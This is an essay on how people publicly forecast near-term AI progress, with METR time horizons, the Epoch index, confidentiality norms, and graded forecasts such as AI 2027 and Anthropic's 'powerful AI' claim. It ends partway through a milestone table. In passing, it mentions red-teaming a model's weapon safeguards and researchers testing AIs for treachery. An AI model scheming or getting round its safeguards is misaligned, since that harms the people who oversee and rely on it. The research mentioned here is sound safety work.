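# Publicly Forecasting Near-Term AI Progress: Methods, Confidentiality and Norms

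## Who forecasts AI progress in public, and which norms apply to them

People inside and outside the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publish predictions of what AI systems will be able to do in the coming months or years. Policymakers and investors act on these predictions, although the companies hold much of the best evidence for them.

Public forecasters can show their arithmetic and still rely on evidence that readers cannot check, as happened in November 2026. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Five days later the AI Futures Project, a small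 forecasting group, moved its forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" earlier. The term means AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August even the group's most bullish member had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, and they name the METR report as their biggest single source. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report moved many people towards earlier dates.

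### The parts of a forecast

A *capability forecast* states what AI systems will be able to do, with a date and a probability. If either is missing, no later event can count against the forecast. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert on its panel saw a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. A forecast is *near-term* if its date is within about two years, so that events soon show whether the forecaster was right.

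Most forecasters spread their probability for a single milestone over many possible dates, and the field calls that spread a *timeline*. The Institute asked its experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most mental work) would arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. Their typical answer was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. People with "short timelines" put much of their probability on the next few years.

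Two forecasters can share a timeline and still seem to disagree if one quotes the *median*, the date with even odds of earlier or later, and the other quotes the *mode*, the single most likely date. Suppose a forecaster in late 2026 gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over the following decades. The mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2029, so "most likely 2027" and "even odds by the end of 2029" both describe the forecast accurately. A headline that gives only the first makes the forecaster sound much surer of an early date than they are.

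*Resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, including which source to use. For the Institute's AGI question, the source is a vote of its own panel. More than half of the panellists must agree that a commercially available system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This detail matters because small changes in the target can move the forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites an expert survey with median forecasts of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

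### What forecasters measure

METR's *time horizon* measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take skilled people. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and establishes how long skilled people need for each. It then has the model attempt them and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, or 80% for a stricter figure. In May 2026 METR estimated an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, meaning that the model succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person about three hours.

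The measure is useful for forecasting because it has grown so regularly. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, counts one doubling every seven months up to the middle of 2024 and one every four months since, a rate that would mean an eightfold increase in a year. Wiblin also gives reasons for caution. The people METR times are new to the code, and an employee who knows it well might sometimes need a tenth of the time. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50% horizon of a given length always completes about a third of the tasks of that length, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest, so it does not have even odds on each task. The measure is also nearing its upper limit. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but by November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities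 are improving rapidly* that capabilities had become harder to measure.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one number. Epoch AI combines them because a single benchmark stops being useful once the best models score near the maximum, which happens to most benchmarks within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Where the same models have taken several benchmarks, their scores show which benchmarks are harder, and a model earns a higher number by doing well on the harder ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium) at 150. A model at 170 would be as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-5 was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

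A *capability jump* is an improvement clearly larger than expected from the recent trend in either measure. If time horizons double every four months, doubling the record after four months is on trend, while doubling it after one month is a jump. A related quantity, *AI research acceleration*, is how much faster AI progress runs because AI systems help with the research. Lifland and colleagues derive a factor of 1.7 from METR's figures for Anthropic. At that rate, ten months bring the progress that would otherwise take seventeen.

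The companies have better data on all of this than anyone else, and much of it is *nonpublic information*, meaning facts known inside a company or shared in confidence. The standard example is test results of an *internal model*, one that a company has trained and may be using but has not released. METR also restricts information about when an evaluation takes place and which developer's model it is testing, according to its description of how it protects confidential information (METR, 2026). A *redaction statement* is a notice, like the one at the top of METR's Anthropic report, of whether the evidence left out of a publication mattered to its conclusions.

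### Who forecasts, and what they stand to gain

Company leaders have the most information about near-term progress, because they know how their internal models perform and how large the next training runs will be. Sarma and colleagues note that some of them expect AGI within one to four years. But leaders also raise money and recruit staff on the expectation of rapid progress. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending on AI at perhaps $600 billion for 2026 and estimates that the new data centres must earn about that much revenue each year to give investors a good return. A chief executive who predicted a decade of slow progress would be arguing against that investment. However, Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share how far AI automates their own research, because they fear competitors, regulators and damage to their reputation. Leaders are therefore more likely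 to be selective about what they disclose than to exaggerate everything.

Employees of AI companies know part of what their company is doing, usually their own team's work, and could lose their jobs over what they say publicly. The best-known case is Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like" and promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond. OpenAI later hired him. While he worked there, he was limited in what he could speculate about publicly, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and the sequel did not appear. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it. Other employees' views reach the public only through staff surveys. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from staff's survey estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and warn that these self-reports may overstate the effect.

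Outside evaluators such as METR review a company's confidential material and publish conclusions about it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that, to be independent, evaluators should hold no equity in the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a subtler one remains because an evaluator needs the company's goodwill to get access again. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

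Independent forecasters work mostly from public evidence and depend on their reputation, which rewards accuracy in the long run and attention in the short run. Some also advocate policies. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in frontier AI development, or at least a substantial slowing, in the same post in which they moved their dates. A sceptic will suspect that the policy shaped the forecast. A more charitable reading is that anyone who sincerely expected such a system in 2027, and thought it dangerous, would call for the same policy. Readers cannot tell from the post alone which is right, so published models and a record of past forecasts matter more for this group than for the others. Independence from the companies also varies. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI and some of its researchers helped to write it, although Epoch AI holds full rights to the index.

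Expert panels pool many people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and *superforecasters*, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Their accuracy is judged by two measures. *Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will occur. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

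Panel surveys are attractive because a panellist gains little from any particular answer, but they are slow, and panellists differ in how much they know. The Institute's survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and METR published its new figure for Claude Mythos Preview before it closed. On the eight-hour tasks, the superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the general public's was 2037. Some industry leaders on the panel presumably know things that the rest do not, and readers cannot tell from a median whose knowledge moved it.

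Traders in prediction markets put money on their forecasts by buying and selling contracts whose value depends on whether a specified event occurs (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, 2026). If a contract pays one dollar when a company releases a model by June and trades at 30 cents, the price implies a chance of about 30%. Traders have a financial incentive to forecast accurately, but not to explain their reasoning. They can also profit from confidential information. OpenAI dismissed an employee who had traded on confidential company information on platforms including Polymarket and Kalshi, according to a *Morning Briefing* (2026) summary of a Wired report.

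### Three kinds of norm

That dismissal shows the first kind of norm, rules with penalties such as losing money, a job or an account. Some of these rules are laws, such as the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers event contracts on federally regulated exchanges in the United States, as Levin and colleagues explain. Others come from employment contracts or a trading platform's terms. Washenko (2026), in *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets*, reported that Kalshi now asks for employment information before it accepts some bets.

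Organisations' written policies often go further than the law and cover speech as well as trading. METR tells staff in its confidentiality policy not to comment on AI developers based on nonpublic information. It also warns that staff can easily slip up by forecasting on public prediction markets about topics where METR may have inside knowledge. Companies far from AI research have begun to write similar clauses. For example, GoDaddy's insider-trading policy covers prediction markets, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*.

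Informal norms govern public forecasting more than law or policy does. Researchers expect one another to show their working, to separate personal views from an employer's and to admit mistakes. Lifland and colleagues, for example, open their November post by warning of possible modelling errors and asking for corrections, though no rule required this. Researchers who ignore these expectations risk only their reputations, and people disagree about what the expectations are. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while having to rely on opaque judgment. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The norms remain unsettled because both points are sound.

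Different norms can apply to the same knowledge depending on how someone uses it. An evaluator who has tested an internal model, for example, risks a legal penalty and breaks her employer's policy if she bets on the model's release date. If she posts a probability on social media without betting, trading law hardly applies, but the policy may still forbid it. If she only tells a friend that her timelines have become shorter, without saying why, even careful colleagues might disagree about whether she has done anything wrong.

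### Four open questions

Anyone who makes or judges a forecast of near-term AI progress faces four questions. The first is what makes a prediction informed, since a confident outsider and a silent insider may both be guessing. The second is what short timelines change. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will come too late if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and a method that suits a forecast for 2050 may be useless for one about next spring. The third is when a prediction discloses information, since even a bare probability from a person with access can reveal part of what that person saw. The fourth is what counts as good practice in publishing, wording and scoring a forecast. This last question is the hardest to answer from evidence because, as Sarma and colleagues found, the field still lacks the resolved forecasts that would show whose probabilities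 deserve trust.

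## Telling an informed prediction from speculation

A well-reasoned forecast can turn out wrong, and a wild guess can come true. Anyone who wants to tell them apart before the date arrives has to look at how the forecaster got there. Five questions help:

1. What exactly would have to happen for the prediction to come true?
2. By what date, and with what probability?
3. What data, or what account of causes, supports it?
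4. What would the forecaster accept as evidence against it?
5. How have the same person's earlier predictions turned out?

A prediction is informed if most of these questions have good answers, and otherwise it is speculation, even when the speaker is famous or works at an AI company.

A precise definition makes it possible to grade a prediction. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions about what AI would manage by the end of the year. One gave an 80% probability that AI would still be unable to play Pokémon or a similarly hard video game as well as a typical ten-year-old. The wording ruled out special training for the game and limited the helper software around the model. The prediction had already proved false by August, because Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May and Anthropic's Fable finished another in June, after about 50 hours of play. Neither result would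 have falsified a vaguer prediction such as "AI will struggle with games." When a forecast's target is vague, someone else has to define it before anyone can test the forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to do this for Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI." A forecast that gives a date but no probability can have the same problem, since "AI could transform medicine by 2028" is consistent with every outcome.

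Sarma and colleagues identify three inputs with predictive value: trends in computing power, the amounts that well-informed investors commit, and the regular way models improve with scale. They also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so good evidence makes a forecast worth debating but doesn't settle whether it is right.

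Few forecasters say in advance what would change their minds. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, lists the evidence that would change each of its ratings. It rates three of the essay's claims on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided. People who expect slow progress should do the same. Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that should make them reconsider: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

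Track records are the scarcest kind of evidence, and the older research on them is discouraging. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. On average they did little better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation, and the most famous did worst. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) compared 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Over a third of the forecasters placed the event 15 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to be exciting but too distant for anyone to hold them to it. Near-term forecasts can be checked soon enough to hold forecasters accountable.

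### Why "sounds like science fiction" is not a test

In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted this kind of progress far sooner. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

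The prediction came true within about a year. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem (Schneier on Security, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, 2026). In July an Anthropic model settled the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Roytburg, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, 2026). In September, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came 28 years ahead of the researchers' median forecast. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

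"Pure fantasy" describes how a claim sounds, so it gave readers in 2025 nothing to check. The question about causes would have been more useful. Computers can check many mathematical answers automatically, so a company can have a model attempt enormous numbers of problems and reward the correct attempts. Anyone who doubted Schmidt could have named the step at which this would stop working. Todd, looking back, does that for his own forecast. He had given such a result only a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insight. His estimate was badly wrong, but it was informed, and he learned from the error which assumption to drop.

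Schmidt's success does not make everything he predicts credible. In April 2025 he also said that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year. It did not, and Todd notes that large effects on employment have not yet appeared.

A prediction's strangeness is some reason to doubt it. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) pointed out to Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project that at almost any moment in history it was correct to predict that one would not live through an Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo answered that people often misjudge which claims are improbable, citing economists who insist that growth can never exceed 10% a year, although growth rates have risen before. The two positions are compatible, because an unfamiliar claim should start with a low probability and then be revised on the evidence.

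### Forecasts, scenarios, goals, warnings and marketing

"AI will do most of our research by 2028" could be any of five kinds of statement, depending on who says it and why. It is a forecast if the speaker is reporting what they expect to happen.

It could also be a line from a *scenario*, a detailed account of one way events might go. Sarma and colleagues compare scenarios to military planning. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, because the consequences would be severe and preparation takes time. A scenario can likewise be useful even if its author gives it a 5% probability.

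A company *goal* has a date but usually no probability. In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to the entry *AI 2027* in a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI described these as internal goals, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might fail completely. In September 2026 OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal and was still working towards the second. Meeting a public deadline deserves credit, but OpenAI set the goal, decided what counted as an intern and graded the result itself. To turn the 2028 goal into a forecast, a reader has to add a definition and an estimate of how often such companies deliver on time. Todd's rough correction, based on the last 18 months, is that whatever company leaders said would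 happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

A *warning* describes a harm that the speaker wants people to prevent. If they prevent it, the warning has worked, and its failure to come true does not count against the speaker. Warnings are therefore hard to score unless they include a condition, such as "if nobody slows development".

*Marketing* is meant to sell something, and it tends to avoid wording that could later prove false. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex as its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues). The claim may well be true, but without a measure of "instrumental", nobody outside the company can say whether the next model is more instrumental.

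### Kokotajlo's essay of 2021

Some predictions don't fit neatly into any of these categories. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote an imaginary history of 2022 to 2026 one year at a time, treating each year as true when writing the next. The essay dates every event but gives almost no probabilities. Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge from it quickly, and challenged critics to produce an equally detailed and more accurate forecast that they had also written in 2021. He based his predictions on existing estimates of how fast computing costs would fall and on what engineers would obviously try next. They could turn models that predict text into chatbots, have the chatbots write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then have several of them check one another's work.

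Collier and Kokotajlo went through the essay together in 2026. These are its main claims, with what happened:

| Claim | Year in the essay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Companies turn large models into chatbots | 2022 | Right |
| Revenue repays training costs of $100 million or more within about a year | 2023 | Right |
| The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | Right, but it began in 2022 |
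| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong; the shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda spreads widely | 2024 | Mostly wrong |
| Companies let models work longer before answering instead of making them bigger | 2025 | Right |
| AI agents grow out of training on games such as Diplomacy | 2025 | Agents came, but from training on mathematics, coding and web research |
| AI assistants do useful paid work | 2026 | Right |
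| Political and religious camps build separate internets | 2026 | Wrong |

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like so far* (2025), an outside assessment, found 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 in the essay *What 2026 Looks Like* and judged 19 completely correct. The share that was plainly wrong rose with distance, from one of nine for 2022 and one of ten for 2023 to five of 16 for 2024. The assessment also rated difficulty, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something no trend suggested, so that safe predictions could not inflate the result. The essay averaged 1.43 on a correctness scale of 0 to 2. Isaac Asimov had scored 0.82 on the same scale, but he was looking 36 years ahead on average. One person did the grading in about an hour, largely by intuition, so the totals are rough.

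Asimov's score comes from a study by the consultancy Arb Research, which Holden Karnofsky discussed in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022). Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes about AI, concluded that the futurists in the study were wrong often, but not so often that careful long-range forecasting is hopeless. Dan Luu was more pessimistic in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He found that most of the well-known futurists he checked had poor records, and that those who did well usually knew their subject in depth. Kokotajlo's essay fits this pattern, since he was following AI research closely and his predictions about the technology itself were his most accurate.

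Readers should not make too much of the essay, for two reasons. It is famous because it held up, and nobody has counted the detailed scenarios from 2021 that did not. One of its misses has also become hard to score. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about AI persuasion, but that its effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, since a company that did it well would hide it. That may be so, but a claim is no longer a forecast if it stands whether or not anyone observes the effect.

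### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *AI 2027*, with far more preparation. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. In their story, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superhuman by the end of that year. They say their goal was predictive accuracy, so readers have reason to grade the scenario as a forecast.

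But the title year was not their median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their median AGI forecasts at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland, with 2027 as the single most likely year. In the podcast episode *50* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explained that 2027 had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that Kokotajlo's median moved later before they finished. They considered shifting the story by a year but decided that the extra work would not change its implications. One of the scenario's authors, commenting on a sceptic's essay called *My AI Predictions for 2027*, described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile prediction for aggressiveness, meaning there was about a four in five chance that events would move more slowly.

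When the group published later medians, several newspapers compared them with the year it had earlier called most likely, and so overstated how far the forecast had moved. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, to the end of 2030 by January 2026. It then moved earlier again as coding agents improved. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes that change mostly to faster growth in time horizons.

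*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expressed progress on each numerical prediction as a speed relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. In February 2026 the average was about 65%. The scenario begins in April 2025, so January 2027 is 21 months in. At 65% speed, those 21 months would take 32, and the events predicted for January 2027 would happen at the end of 2027. Those predicted for December 2027 would happen in the middle of 2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August.

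Individual results varied widely around the average. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario's leading company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic, by Todd's figures, was earning at a rate of around $65 billion. In the February grading, the speed-up of AI research was far behind schedule, mainly because the authors had come to think they had set its starting point too high.

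Self-grading of this kind depends on choices that a reader should look for. In this case, the published graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the predicted speed when measured against that graph, but at 104% when measured against the intended curve.

An independent check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favorable and put the mid-2025 predictions only about a month behind. The wiki entry on *AI 2027* cautions that the success of the early predictions is little evidence for the later ones, because the early ones mostly extended benchmark trends, while the later ones depend on a disputed theory about AI improving itself.

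Some evidence on the disputed part has since appeared. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November 2026 that, by METR's estimate for Anthropic, the AI-driven acceleration of research is five months ahead of the scenario. This supports the scenario's central mechanism but counts against the group's own forecasting model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had given such an acceleration by November a chance below 4%. The group has several possible explanations but no firm conclusion, which is a good reason to treat the replacement forecast with some care.

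### What speculation is good for

Trends show where a known quantity is heading, but they give no information about events that nobody has started to measure. Writing a story forces the author to fill those gaps. Kokotajlo says he only thought to ask how chatbots would come to describe their own feelings, and how companies would respond, because his story had reached the point where people would be asking them. The essay also describes safety researchers contriving situations in which an AI could gain from treachery and then arguing over the confusing results, which is much of what happened in 2025. Writing a story can also reveal that an outcome that seemed likely in the abstract needs steps that the author cannot make plausible.

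Concrete stories also show whether people really disagree. Two people can argue about "fast takeoff", then each write down the sequence of events they expect and find that their predictions are nearly the same.

Detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true. If ten claims are independent and each has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. Most readers don't grasp this intuitively. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another group to estimate the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher probabilities, though the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone. When Tetlock had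 experts work through detailed scenarios, they raised their probabilities for so many different outcomes that the totals came to well over 100%.

Kokotajlo accepts that each added layer of speculation makes a scenario as a whole less likely, and sees scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting. That seems right, provided the author publishes the probabilities with the scenario. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts show how much uncertainty a single scenario leaves out. They estimated when there would be an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that this would happen before January 2027 and a 10% chance that it would happen after April 2030. Lifland's equivalent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

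### Good records on technology, weaker ones on politics

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations on technical questions, and that those reputations will not carry over to the questions that matter next. The technical claims in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay mostly held up, while its claims about propaganda, censorship and divided internets mostly failed. *AI 2027* shows a similar split. In its scenario, China merges its AI laboratories and concentrates their computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo attributes the forecasters' success to taking steady growth curves seriously when others found the implications absurd. No such curve exists for how American politicians will come to see AI risk, or whether Washington and Beijing will negotiate.

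The outside assessment of the 2021 essay had already noted the same pattern, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* names the public prominence of AI as the scenario's biggest error. But the essay and the scenario have the same lead author, so they are closer to one forecasting record than two. Kokotajlo also got some non-technical predictions right. He foresaw the chip conflict, though not its date, and expected no visible effect on economic growth by 2026. Tetlock's results support Nardo more strongly, because the experts he studied did badly at forecasting politics even though many were forecasting in their own specialities.

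This is a reason to judge a forecaster's record separately for each kind of question, and to check which kind a given forecast depends on. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically possible, leaving out the chance that governments or companies slow it down. A reader who wants to know what will happen in 2027 has to add that political forecast, and the group's record on technical questions offers little help with it.

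## Writing a forecast that can be checked

A forecaster needs to write down seven things before publishing: the event, the measure, the source that will settle the question, the deadline, the probability, any conditions, and what happens if the measure disappears. Most take a sentence. An example of a condition is the AI Futures Project's assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If one of the seven is missing, often nobody notices until the deadline, when the forecaster and the critics discover they had different predictions in mind.

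### What to write down

The event must be something that either has or hasn't happened by a given day. The threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy shows how wording can blur this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) breaks the threshold into two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. The words "or expect" allow the company to meet the threshold before the progress happens. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the safety report for its model Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. A day later, it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026)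 points out that both statements can be true. But if two people had bet on whether Anthropic would cross the threshold that week, each could have claimed to have won.

The measure turns the event into a number. METR changed its collection of tasks in January 2026, so a forecast about time horizons should name the version it uses or accept whichever version METR is using at the deadline. It should also give the success rate. METR estimated a three-hour horizon for Claude Mythos Preview at 80% success, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR's estimate at 50% success was at least 16 hours.

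The source that settles the question should be public and, where possible, independent of the forecaster. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal that nearly meets this standard. In February 2026 the company set out to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways round its models' safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the hundreds of outsiders, combined, whom Anthropic rewards for finding such flaws, and the test was a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic announced that it had finished on 6 October. Outsiders can follow all of this, but Anthropic judged its own success. It also gave no probability other than "moderate confidence", which one reader might take as 50% and another as 75%.

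A forecaster needs to give an exact date for the deadline and specify what must happen by then. A company can train a model months before releasing it, so "by June" could refer to the training, the release or the first published test.

The conditions attached to a forecast matter more than they did a year ago. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the building of their successors and described voluntary steps Anthropic had already taken. A forecaster who writes "if there is no deliberate slowdown" should say whether one company delaying one release would count. Otherwise the forecaster can use the condition to excuse any forecast that comes true late. It also helps to give a probability for the condition itself, because readers need the overall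 probability to plan. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance if nobody slows down and a 20% chance if somebody does, and thinks there is a 75% chance that nobody will. The overall probability is then about 58%.

Finally, a model may exceed the range of the chosen measure. METR described Mythos Preview as near the top of what it could measure without new tasks. A forecast about longer tasks therefore needs a fallback, such as a second measure, a named judge or a rule that the question becomes void. It also needs a rule for results like "at least 16 hours", which would settle a forecast of at least 10 hours but not one of at least 20.

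### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. Its blog post about them said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines and work on their own for hours, days or weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" because a company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

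The forecast has an event and an approximate deadline, but no measure, judge or number. Nobody has an agreed test for whether a machine is as clever as a Nobel laureate. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, therefore asked in autumn 2025 what work such a system would be able to do, and arrived at three claims:

1. It could do all or virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people could.
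2. In most scientific fields, it could do virtually all of a given laboratory's or company's research that people can do remotely.
3. It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly false if AI plainly could do none of these at the start of July 2027. He read "early 2027" as the first third of the year but gave Anthropic until the end of the first half. He considers the claim about AI research the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at an AI company. Outsiders might have to wait to judge it, because a company could keep its best system private.

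Anthropic did not write these criteria and could dispute them. It might say, for example, that it meant a system able to replace any one scientist, not a whole laboratory, which also depends on its staff thinking in different ways. Greenblatt rejects that reading because a "country" of geniuses would surely include such variety. He is probably right, but critics should not have to guess what Anthropic meant.

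#### "We expect" and "could"

Anthropic used several wordings for what seems to be one belief. The blog post attributed "we expect" to an earlier essay by Amodei, but he had written only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

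Greenblatt takes "we expect" to mean more than 50%, "could" to mean perhaps 25% or more, and the sentence about the Administration to mean perhaps 80% by its later date. These differences affect how harshly to judge a miss. If powerful AI does not arrive by the forecast date, a 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 and a 25% forecast gets 0.06. "Could" without a number cannot be scored, because it is compatible with 1%. A company that publishes both wordings can later point to whichever one suits it, even if nobody planned that. Greenblatt settled on 50% as a fair reading of Anthropic's view and gave 6% as his own estimate. He added that one can learn little about a forecaster from a single failed forecast at 50%, provided the forecaster admits the failure.

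#### Signs to look for on the way

If a forecast this drastic is right, some of its consequences should be visible before the deadline. Anthropic had published almost no predictions of these, so Greenblatt at Redwood Research wrote some. He started from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a comparable system arrives in September 2027. He judged that the world of October 2025 resembled the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before that point. Anthropic's forecast left only 17 months from October 2025, so he shortened the rest of the scenario's timeline to about 60% of its length.

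| Date | How much faster research engineers work | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes one-day tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | – | Does virtually all research engineering |
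| February 2027 | – | Does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Counts as powerful AI |

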